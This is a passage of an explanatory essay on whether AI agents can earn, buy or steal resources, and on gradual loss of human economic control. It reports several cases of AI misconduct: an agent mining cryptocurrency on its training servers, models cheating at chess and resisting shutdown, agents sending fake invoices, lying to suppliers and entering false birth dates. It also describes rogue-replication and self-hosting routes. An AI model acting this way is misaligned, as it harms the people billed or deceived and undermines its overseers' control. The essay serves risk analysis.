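Cost is another reason. The agent that writes a daily note on token prices needs ten cents' worth of data. If its model costs a dollar an hour to run and it spends two hours on an outside job that pays $1.50, it loses 50 cents and delivers the note late.

The benefit of extra money also tends to shrink as an agent gets more of it. Suppose each thing an agent could buy is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to its goal. On average, the best of n such options is worth n/(n + 1). A second option raises this average from 0.50 to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. If the effort of earning money for one more option subtracts 0.05, the second is worth it but the tenth isn't. An agent that values every additional digit of pi equally, to use one of Bostrom's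 examples, might never reach the point where earning more isn't worth the effort.

Developers could also give an agent a limited goal, but Bostrom shows that this may not stop it from seeking resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its work as long as checking had no downside for the agent.

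Whether an agent stops checking its work depends on what each check costs it. Suppose success is worth $100, the agent estimates a 1% chance that it made a mistake, and each check halves that chance at a cost of ten cents. The first check is worth 50 cents, the second 25 cents and the third 12.5 cents. The fourth is worth about 6 cents, so the agent stops after three. But this works only if the agent counts the ten cents as a loss. If it is spending its principal's money and its goal doesn't include saving any, every check is free to the agent. A deadline also helps, because money that arrives after the note is due can't improve the note.

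An agent might have a reason to protect the people it trades with. The philosopher Gallow finds that advanced agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues, in Thorstad's summary, that taking power from humans could reduce those options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that depends on buying things needs somebody to sell them, though this gives it no reason to treat the sellers fairly.

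### What AI systems have done

The clearest reported case of an AI system trying to get money without instructions comes from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step work. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, the computation that networks such as Bitcoin reward with new coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which ROME was running code. The agent had used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had connected to an outside computer without permission.

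ROME was not asked to mine and didn't need to for its tasks, so the mining doesn't look like overzealous work on a task. It also took computing power away from the agent's own training. *Let It Flow* calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training the agent to use tools by trial and error, which might suggest that the mining served some further goal. But its account of the incident doesn't identify such a goal, a wallet that received the coins, or anything the agent tried to buy. ROME's training could also explain the mining without any further goal. ROME learned from about a million public collections of computer code, which presumably included mining programs, and trial-and-error training encourages an agent to try unusual actions. The evidence that ROME was really pursuing resources would be much stronger if it had sent coins to a wallet it could use and later spent them,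 or had mined more when it was short of computing power.

The ROME incident shows that an agent can, without being asked, misuse computing power in a way that could make money, but it isn't evidence that the agent had plans for the money. News coverage read more into the incident. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes digital money as a way for agents to enter the economy, set up businesses and exchange funds. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects ROME to the theory of convergent goals.

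Laboratory tests have mostly looked at kinds of power-seeking other than seeking money. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review that compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two such tests. In one, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes cheated, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. This looks like overzealous pursuit of a task, and unlike Omohundro's robot, the agents did not seek money to hire a tutor. In the other, models solving a series of maths problems sometimes prevented their own shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. This result is harder to classify, because a model might resist in order to finish the problems or because it has learned to value staying in operation.

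*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often AI agents resist shutdown or acquire resources, using 168 trials per model across a range of tasks. It also counts related shortcuts that may not strictly be instrumental convergence, so a model's overall score alone can't show how strongly the model is drawn to resources. The number of trials also limits the results. By a standard statistical rule, a model that never misbehaved in 168 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 1.8%, or 18,000 incidents in a million tasks.

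*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that a systematic review found many systems that exploited badly specified goals, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper suggests that the systems were probably not sophisticated enough yet. That may be true, but it lets supporters of the power-seeking theory explain away the missing evidence. The explanation will become less convincing if agents grow much more capable and clear cases still don't appear.

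A weak form of the third premise has some support, because AI systems do sometimes take resources that nobody offered them. None of these studies describes a system that built up savings for a purpose of its own. Alarm would be justified even if only a few systems did this, but some of them would have to persist, because an agent that mines for an hour and then stops won't be able to buy much.

### Computing power and AI models

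Part of the fifth premise is that an AI system with enough money can buy real power. Whether this is true depends on what people will sell to the system and whether money is what it lacks.

Computing power is the most worrying purchase, because an agent could use it to run more copies of itself. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, buy computing power and multiply. Marino and Juels note that METR's tests for self-replication included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Getting a wallet is no longer much of an obstacle, since developers now routinely give agents one. The self-copying agents that Qu and colleagues described in 2026 would follow much the same cycle.

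An agent often needs only money to rent a small server. A host that accepts digital money and asks few questions will rent one for a couple of dollars a day. An agent that wanted a large amount of computing power would need much more money and also a seller's trust. Suppose an advanced AI processor rents for $2 an hour. A thousand of them would cost $48,000 a day. All the x402 payments that Hodge counted add up to about $52.7 million, enough to rent roughly 3,000 processors for a year. Leading AI companies use far more than that. A supplier with thousands of processors to rent also usually wants to know who its customer is, because it is relying on a long contract and has scarce equipment to allocate. If governments and suppliers grew more worried about rogue agents, they could shut those agents out of most of the supply of computing power, while small servers remained easy to rent.

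Most adults could rent a server, so an agent's ability to do so is weak evidence that it could cause a catastrophe, which would take much rarer skills or far more resources.

Access to an AI model is cheap, but the seller can withdraw it. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that accept cryptocurrency for the use of language models. An agent that relies on such a service needs another supplier if the company behind the model refuses to serve it, however much money the agent has. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an agent built on one of these needs only a computer powerful enough to run it. The owners of the best private models don't sell copies, so even a rich agent could only pay for their output.

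### People, influence and lawyers

An agent can also pay people to do what it can't do itself. On the website RentAHuman, for example, AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Money is probably the main thing an agent needs for a simple errand, such as photographing a shopfront or delivering a parcel. Workers may not care who the customer is as long as they get paid.

Harder jobs need more than money. An agent that hires someone to repair a server has to describe the fault, choose a competent person and check the result, perhaps without being able to see the machine. The worker also needs permission to enter the building, which the agent can't grant unless it has authority there. Skilled people may want a contract, a reference or a conversation before they agree to work for a stranger, and many would refuse a job that looked illegal. An agent could divide a harmful project into errands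 that each seem innocent, but it would have to coordinate them without letting any worker understand the whole project.

Hiring people also makes an agent easier to stop. Any worker could ask questions, keep the messages or go to the police. An agent that could do all its work with software would avoid this risk. For a project that needs a laboratory, a warehouse or a team of engineers, physical access and human cooperation may be harder to get than money.

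An agent can buy some influence by paying for advertisements, paying people to promote a product or funding a campaign that already has supporters. Forsage showed that a payment system can even create a sales force by rewarding people for recruiting others. But money buys people's attention more easily than their belief. A newspaper or a politician with a reputation to protect may want to know who is paying, and many countries restrict who may give money to election campaigns. Truth Terminal gained influence by attracting attention first and money afterwards. An agent that was good at persuading people might not need to spend much.

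An AI system can buy only some kinds of legal help, because it isn't a legal person. It can pay for a standard contract or a company registration form, but a lawyer can only represent a person or an organisation, and in many countries must check who the client is. The system can't sue a supplier that cheats it, sign a lease in its own name or own the company it has paid to register. It needs a person or an existing company to do these things on its behalf, and whoever agrees may also be able to take the money.

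## Whether AI systems can earn enough to support themselves

An AI agent needs money to rent servers and hire people, and so far most of that money has come from people. The fourth premise in the case for alarm is that AI systems can get enough money on their own to pay at least for the computers they run on. Several groups have tested this by giving agents real bank accounts and tracking how much money came in.

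### Agents told to make money

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes the simplest of these tests. The company gave each of seven leading AI models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. It told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom bought anything. Their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself.

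The agents spent about $360 of their starting money. Running the models cost about another $2,800, or $133 per agent per day, which is more than five times the $24 a day allowed in the illustrative budget for a self-supporting agent. An agent selling a $49 service would need almost three customers a day just to pay for its model. Nearly all the agents spent most of their time idle, and one paused for more than 40 hours in a row, so a busy agent would probably have cost more.

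The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model tried to sell checks of public computer code. It emailed free reports to the owners of the code until its email services blocked it. It then found that Stripe would email an invoice to anyone, and used it to send 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each to people who had ordered nothing. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". These invoices and another $81 of invoices from an agent built on Grok 4.5 totaled $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out and cancelled every invoice.

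These invoices could have made more money than any of the agents' honest plans. If the Qwen agent's costs were about average, at $450, it needed to collect less than 4% of what it billed to break even, and some people do pay bills they don't recognise. But the agent might not have kept the money for long, because Stripe could have closed the account or returned the payments, and anyone who paid by card could have disputed the charge.

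Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which the agent took over an existing business, GutCheck, a diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome that had 61 users. Given $350 and 24 hours, the agent gained five users and no revenue. It spent $99.50 on a service that supplies people to test apps, and set up the order so that the testers had a reason to buy the app, in effect paying its own customers. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, and the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

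The instructions may have encouraged the agent to buy customers. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives the full prompt, in which the agent was told that the company would close and its assets would be sold unless revenue and user numbers grew markedly, and that any unspent money would count for nothing. An agent with those instructions has little reason to save money and a strong reason to raise the user count by any means available.

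Several of the agent's other problems had little to do with business sense. Bot-detection software kept it from posting on websites, and it couldn't log in properly to buy advertisements. A fault at the bank made one of its payment cards unusable. The web browser used up the computer's memory and froze everything for three hours without the agent noticing. Better tools would fix some of these problems even if the model stayed the same. When a patient group's website blocked the agent, it asked for help, and the group's founder agreed to post its message.

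### How much the failures prove

Seven failures in seven attempts are not conclusive. If each agent had a one-in-three chance of making a sale, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time. Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once, so one bad idea on the first morning could determine a model's result.

Many people who started a business with $300 and no customers would also earn nothing in three days, and the test had no human participants for comparison. The open-ended instruction made the task harder, because each agent had to invent something to sell and then find a buyer. An agent that took on jobs people had already advertised would skip both steps.

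However, more time may not be enough. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of an AI agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. At the end of its second day it had earned nothing, and it had found another agent whose site still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Both were selling kits for running a business with an AI agent, and any other agent could write such a kit.

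### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

A test that began on 30 November 2026 used newer models and stricter rules. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for 15 online businesses, five each run by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000. The rules banned unsolicited messages and the sale of anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

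The businesses made 12 sales totaling $826 and lost $2,742. Every sale came from a Google advertisement. Bottleneck Labs' agents had relied mainly on email, and people saw their advertisements only 76 times. The models in the later test were also more capable, but the comparison suggests that how an agent looks for customers matters a great deal.

Claude made 11 of the sales. One of its businesses, a same-day funeral programme service, took in $338 from two orders but spent about $841. Astra sold nothing but still came first, because it lost only $89 per business on average. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. It was still correct for these 77 hours, because all fifteen businesses lost money.

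Claude may have been fairly close to covering its ordinary expenses. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. This estimate assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, and it leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish. Qu and colleagues had complained in April that tests of agents rarely measure revenue and operating costs together, which is still a problem.

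The agents also depended on people for some tasks. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini did more by itself, but it twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms. Claude refused to do this because the dates would be false. Forms designed for people therefore obstruct honest agents more than dishonest ones, at least until someone checks the answers.

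### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic reported on Project Vend, in which a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office, where customers were easier to find because people already walked past. Anthropic regarded the shop as a first test of whether AI could manage and acquire economic resources. The first shopkeeper lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

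The shop later improved. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which runs the shop with Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it became a bit boring. After a year, he doubted people could do much better. This is the most favourable report of an AI-run business so far, but it comes from someone whose company builds such businesses. The customers work for an AI company and may enjoy buying from an AI shopkeeper. A shop can also profit from snacks without earning enough to pay for the model that runs it.

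A café in Stockholm is a harder test because it has to attract the public and employ staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona received a budget of about $21,000. Mona hired baristas through online advertisements, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. In roughly its first four weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was the ordinary cost of opening a café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, apparently because it failed to keep track of what it had already bought.

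The real businesses compare as follows:

| Test | Time | Revenue | Spending, apart from the AI model | Cost of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with an existing app | 24 hours | $0 | $99.50 | Probably about $350 |
| Seven agents starting from nothing | 72 hours | $0 | $360 | About $2,800 |
| Fifteen online businesses | 77 hours | $826 | About $3,570 | Not published |
| Stockholm café | About four weeks | $5,700 | Over $16,000 | Not stated |

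Agents do far better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the test ends early if it goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay.

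Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both the results and the cost of running three of the models. The balances are averages over several runs:

| Model | Balance after a simulated year | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

The scores don't include the cost of the model, but subtracting it would make little difference. GPT-6 Sol cost less than 1% of its simulated profit to run. AI agents could already support themselves if real businesses were like this, but the simulation provides a machine in a place where people want drinks, and a formula sets how many they buy from the price, weather and time of year. The online businesses had to persuade strangers to visit.

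The simulation is also a poor guide to which model sells best. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in the simulation. The model recognised the test, remembered details from a paper about it and suspected that its customers and suppliers were fake. It placed small orders and so missed bulk discounts. A few weeks later, it made nearly all the sales in the test with real customers.

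Some models also cheated in the simulation. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers about what others had offered and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old prices were each about a fifth lower than they really were. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so the simulation doesn't suggest that an agent has to be dishonest to make money.

### Working for strangers

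An agent could do freelance work instead of running a business. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite its 2025 result, in which a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That agent used much weaker models than those available now, so the figure is mainly useful as a starting point.

More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A freelance agent could cover its costs without meeting that standard, however. The agent in the illustrative budget breaks even if customers accept about 28% of its work and keep sending it jobs after rejecting the rest.

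An agent can also make money by producing a lot of mediocre work. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from the platforms that hosted them. That is about ten cents a post and $29 a day, a little less than the illustrative agent's daily costs of $34.

The agents that emailed people for work in September 2026 had much lower costs. Bronsdon links them to iLands, a platform where agents run on their own and accept commissions. It isn't clear who started each one. Bronsdon wrote to Pip, the agent that had contacted the philosopher Henry Shevlin, but got no reply. He suspected that a flood of messages had used up its budget. Other agents soon wrote to him. One, called Carl, had found his podcast in a directory and offered to compose theme music for $25. It had sent similar offers to several other podcasts.

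Bronsdon paid an agent called Sarah Kelly $5 for an article and $3 for an additional section. According to the article, agents on iLands spend credits that cost about a dollar per thousand. A short reply uses about ten credits, and a full day uses between a few hundred and a few thousand. If Sarah received all $8, it could run for at least a couple of days and perhaps for several weeks. When an agent runs out of credits, the platform pauses it until it gets more. The agent wrote the article, so its description of its own finances may not be reliable.

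Even if the figures are right, they don't show that Sarah could support itself elsewhere. iLands sets the price of credits and could be charging less than the computing costs. Sarah's income came first from gifts and then from jobs on the platform. Bronsdon, the first outside customer, was curious about what it is like to be an agent, and few people will keep paying for that once emails from agents become common. The Grok agent in Bottleneck Labs' test emailed hundreds of people who had posted on a job-seekers' forum. Some told it to stop, and one started a public discussion to complain about the spam.

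### Stealing instead of earning

An agent that can't find customers might steal. The best measurements of how well AI models can do this concern smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and may have flaws that let an outsider take it. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, researchers tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, using simulated blockchains so that no real money was at risk. Together the models found a way to take money from about half of the contracts.

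The models' training data may have described some of those thefts. Simulated thefts from contracts that were robbed after the training data ended were worth up to $4.6 million. But the researchers already knew that these contracts had flaws, and a real thief would first have to find the flawed contracts among many sound ones. When two models examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, they found two new flaws worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, leaving a profit of $218, which would support the illustrative agent for about six days.

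The average profit is a poor measure of the danger because theft pays unevenly. An agent could search for months and find nothing, or it could find one flaw worth millions and no longer need customers. At $34 a day, $4.6 million would last more than 300 years. The models in the study are also a year old, and newer ones can presumably find more flaws. But developers can use the same models to check their contracts before publishing them, and thieves compete for the flaws that remain.

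Stolen money is also harder to keep than earned money. Victims have a reason to trace it, and if it is in stablecoins, the issuer may freeze it. An agent that sells weather forecasts gives nobody a similar reason to look for its server. But one successful theft could support an agent for a long time without it having to keep finding customers.

### Falling costs and falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the illustrative agent's model became that much cheaper, the model's cost would fall from $24 to $1.85 a day. The agent's total costs would fall from $34 to about $12 a day, and it could break even if customers accepted one job in ten.

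But every other agent would benefit from the same savings and could charge less. If customers still accepted 30% of the work, the agent in this example would break even at just under $4 a job, so competition that pushed the price from $12 to $4 would cancel the whole gain. An agent could keep more of the savings if it had something that others couldn't quickly copy, such as a good reputation or loyal customers.

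The vending simulation gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. According to Andon Labs, when GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location, their balances were 27%, 12% and 25% lower, respectively, than when each ran a machine without rivals. These are averages over only four games. With hundreds of agents offering the same service, prices might fall much further.

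The price of the best models also falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that the new versions cost 20% less than the previous ones. An agent that needs the strongest model to beat its rivals would save much less than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. A self-supporting agent may do better with a cheaper model that is almost as good. For example, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as Astra in the vending simulation at about an eighth of the cost.

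Cheaper models would not make an agent profitable if it had no customers, and they would do little to help businesses like those in Andon Labs' test, which spent heavily on advertising. Astra's businesses lost an average of $89 each, $65 of it on advertisements. Google sells advertisements by auction, so the price of a click would probably rise if more agents tried to reach the same people.

Models are also getting better at running businesses. The best score on Andon Labs' simulation has been rising by about $822 a month. If real sales improved at a similar pace, some agents might soon cover their costs in favourable markets. They would then have to stay profitable as other agents copied them. Many agents might each earn money for a few weeks, with only a few lasting longer.

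### When the model's provider says no

An agent also has to turn its money into a working computer and a model to run on it. RepliBench, a 2025 test by the UK AI Security Institute, measured the separate skills this requires. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models tested could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

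Most of the agents in the business tests used a private model, which its owner could refuse to serve. An agent that was cut off could switch to another company's model, but its instructions and habits might not work as well there.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem. Many hosting companies can run the same model, so an agent that loses one supplier can move to another without changing how it works. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so once an open-weight model is good enough to support itself, no single company can take that ability away.

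Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In the vending simulation, the best Chinese models are about 111 days behind the best Western ones, according to Andon Labs. If that gap held in real markets, agents might be able to support themselves with open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw, a few months after private models first made this possible.

Running its own model would be expensive for a single agent. If a large model needed eight advanced processors at $2 an hour each, the processors would cost $384 a day. With the other $10 in the illustrative budget, the agent would need about 33 paid jobs a day at $12 each. A company that serves thousands of customers can keep its processors busy and charge each customer much less. Decentralised networks, which combine computers from many owners, might be harder to cut off, but Allen and colleagues say the networks'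 developers still need to compare their costs with those of centralised services more rigorously.

Copies of an agent could share the cost of running one model. If 40 agents used the same eight processors, each would pay less than $10 a day. Self-hosting is therefore much more practical for a large group of agents than for one. But the whole group would depend on one set of machines, and the hosting company could shut down every agent at once.

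## How people could lose control through many ordinary transactions

People could lose control of part of the economy even if no AI agent ever earns enough to cover its own costs. Suppose a baker whose time is worth $20 an hour spends 90 minutes a week approving orders for supplies. This costs about $130 a month and catches mistakes worth perhaps $10, so it makes sense to let an agent place the orders with the bakery's bank card. The flour mill makes a similar calculation and lets an agent set its prices, and the haulage company lets one buy its fuel. Each business saves money and can cancel the arrangement at any time.

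After a few years, agents might decide what most businesses in the chain buy, from whom and at what price, without anyone having decided to hand over the whole chain. The banks could still refuse the payments but would have no reason to, because every agent is following its instructions. The baker could go back to approving orders, but would have higher costs than rival bakers and might no longer know any suppliers. This route to losing control needs only the first of the five premises in the case for alarm, that software can make payments without a person acting each time.

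### Why economies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shoppers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and shoppers can afford it because they also do work that somebody needs.

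People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and their choice of employer. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence of ordinary work and shopping matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, who would have less to spend. A harmful business that couldn't find willing staff could use AI instead, and a strike would no longer stop production.

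Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI even if their managers disliked it. A company that has people check every decision is slower and more expensive to run than one that doesn't. The change could also start before the technology is ready. If students expect AI to do bookkeeping in five years, fewer of them will train as bookkeepers, and companies will have to rely on AI because there are too few bookkeepers to hire.

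Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy even though the economy looks wealthy.

### Purchases that nobody wanted

Shopping agents could weaken people's influence over what gets produced, even while people still have plenty of money. When many people want oat milk, its price rises and farmers grow more oats. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that this works less well if agents do the buying and misjudge what their users want. Each user ends up with some of the wrong goods. The mistakes can also change market prices, so that producers can no longer tell from them what people want.

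According to Hadfield and Koh, prices stay accurate if the market is so large that no single buyer affects the price much, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 households each want ten litres of milk a month, and each agent's order is typically two litres too high or too low. If the errors are independent, total demand will typically be off by about 200 litres out of 100,000, which farmers won't notice. If all the agents use the same model and it orders two litres too many for everyone, demand will be 20,000 litres too high, and farmers will produce a fifth more milk than people want.

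The usual theoretical case for markets doesn't cover this situation. It rests on a theorem that, under ideal conditions, market trade reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) notes that the usual reading of this theorem treats the chooser and the person whose welfare counts as the same, whereas delegation to AI separates them. The paper therefore questions whether market prices would keep their usual meaning. Still, agents can compare far more offers than people do, which strengthens competition. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which agents' distorted choices lower prices so much that consumers gain overall.

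In Anthropic's office experiment *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had a budget of $100 and no chance to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people were broadly satisfied, although one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The baker can cancel an agent that buys badly, but might not notice the bad deals.

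In *Magentic Marketplace*, a larger simulation, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had up to 100 customers' agents order from up to 300 businesses' agents. When a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. But the agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Because the agents shared this bias, it would not average out, and businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

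Customers also benefited less when the search tool returned 100 results instead of three. The benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old, and newer ones may shop more carefully. But even a much smaller shared bias would distort prices, because adding more buyers with the same bias doesn't cancel it.

### Money that circulates among agents

Agents already buy data from software, and they could increasingly produce things that only other agents use. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes a "self-sustaining cycle" in which agents make data sets and workflows for one another. Such a cycle would affect people's income.

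Suppose people spend $100 on services sold by agents. From each dollar it receives, an agent pays some to people, as wages, rent or profit. It keeps two cents in its wallet and spends the rest with other agents, which do the same. If an agent pays people a fraction *p* of each dollar and keeps a fraction *k*, people eventually get back *p*/(*p* + *k*) of the original $100:

| Paid to people from each dollar | Total received by agents | People get back | Agents keep |
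|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $192 | $96 | $4 |
| 10 cents | $833 | $83 | $17 |
| 1 cent | $3,333 | $33 | $67 |

If the agents kept nothing, people would get back the whole $100 in every row, however many times it changed hands first. So a fall in the share of payments going to people doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. The harm in the table comes from the two cents that agents repeatedly keep as the money circulates.

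Even the situation in the last row needn't hurt anybody if people own the agents, because the $67 in the wallets belongs to them. They would lose it only if they couldn't withdraw it, or if competition forced them to keep reinvesting it. It also matters which people own the agents. If the baker's assistant lost the job to an agent and owns no share in any agent, the profits go to somebody else.

People could also lose out because agents want the same scarce things. Suppose people now do 70% of all spending, and the economy then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%. They are richer, as in relative disempowerment, because they can spend $100 for every $70 they used to spend. But if the supply of land can't grow, and people and agents spend the same proportion of their money on it, people's share of the land falls from 70% to 10%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative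 AI* (2026) warns of a similar conflict over energy, land and minerals. Landowners would profit from the higher prices, while tenants would pay higher rents.

Hadfield and Koh discuss a more extreme model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. The mutants take over, all economic activity becomes AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The conclusion depends heavily on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, and an owner who kept good accounts would eventually notice a machine that never paid anything out.

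Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting a real shift of this kind by measuring the scale of unsupervised AI spending and AI's share of the economy. The volume of payments between agents would be a poor substitute. It rises about 17-fold in the table, but readers can't tell from that increase alone whether people got back $96 or $33. Simulations are easier to measure. For example, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) records every payment in a town of 100 agents over 26 simulated weeks.

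### The border with the human economy

How far trouble among agents spreads depends on how closely their economy is connected to everyone else's. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies along two axes. One is origin, meaning whether somebody designed the economy or it emerged as people adopted agents. The other is permeability, or how much events inside the agent economy affect the human economy and the reverse. The combinations might look like this:

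| | Little passes across the border | Much passes across the border |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A simulated market used for testing | An office market where agents trade people's real belongings |
| **Emerged** | Agents trading points that nobody else accepts | Agents buying from one another with stablecoins |

Tomašev and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, expect that unless people change course, a vast agent economy will emerge without deliberate design and be highly permeable. A fully permeable agent economy would consist of agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They stress that no single actor controls permeability. A company that let its agents trade only inside a closed market might lose customers to rivals that didn't, so separating the agent economy from the ordinary one requires cooperation.

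A separate machine currency could slow the spread of losses from AI agents to people. The stablecoins that agents now use are also worth about a dollar each to people, so a loss among agents is immediately a loss in dollars. Suppose agents instead paid each other in credits, and an official exchange converted no more than $500 worth into dollars each day. If a fault let one agent drain $10,000 worth of credits from the others, it could turn only $500 into dollars on the first day. Somebody would have time to notice and close the exchange, whereas the full $10,000 could be gone in seconds if the agents used stablecoins.

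A separate currency would offer only partial protection. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, and suggest some human oversight of the exchange. People who had bought credits could still lose what they paid. If agents could transfer credits freely, traders might set up an unofficial market and avoid the daily limit. A separate currency would also limit the use of resources less effectively than the flow of money. If credits bought computing power, agents would use real processors and electricity whether or not anyone converted a credit into dollars.

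It could also let a community decide who gets scarce resources. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that x402 determines whether an agent can pay, but that no agent protocol yet determines which agent gets a resource when many want it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same number of credits to bid with, so that rich users can't simply outbid poor ones. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, as the stronger model did in Anthropic's office.

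A machine currency doesn't have to weaken human control the way bitcoin does. If credits could leave the agent economy only through a supervised exchange, people would have a control point that they lack when agents pay each other in stablecoins.

### Similar agents, similar mistakes

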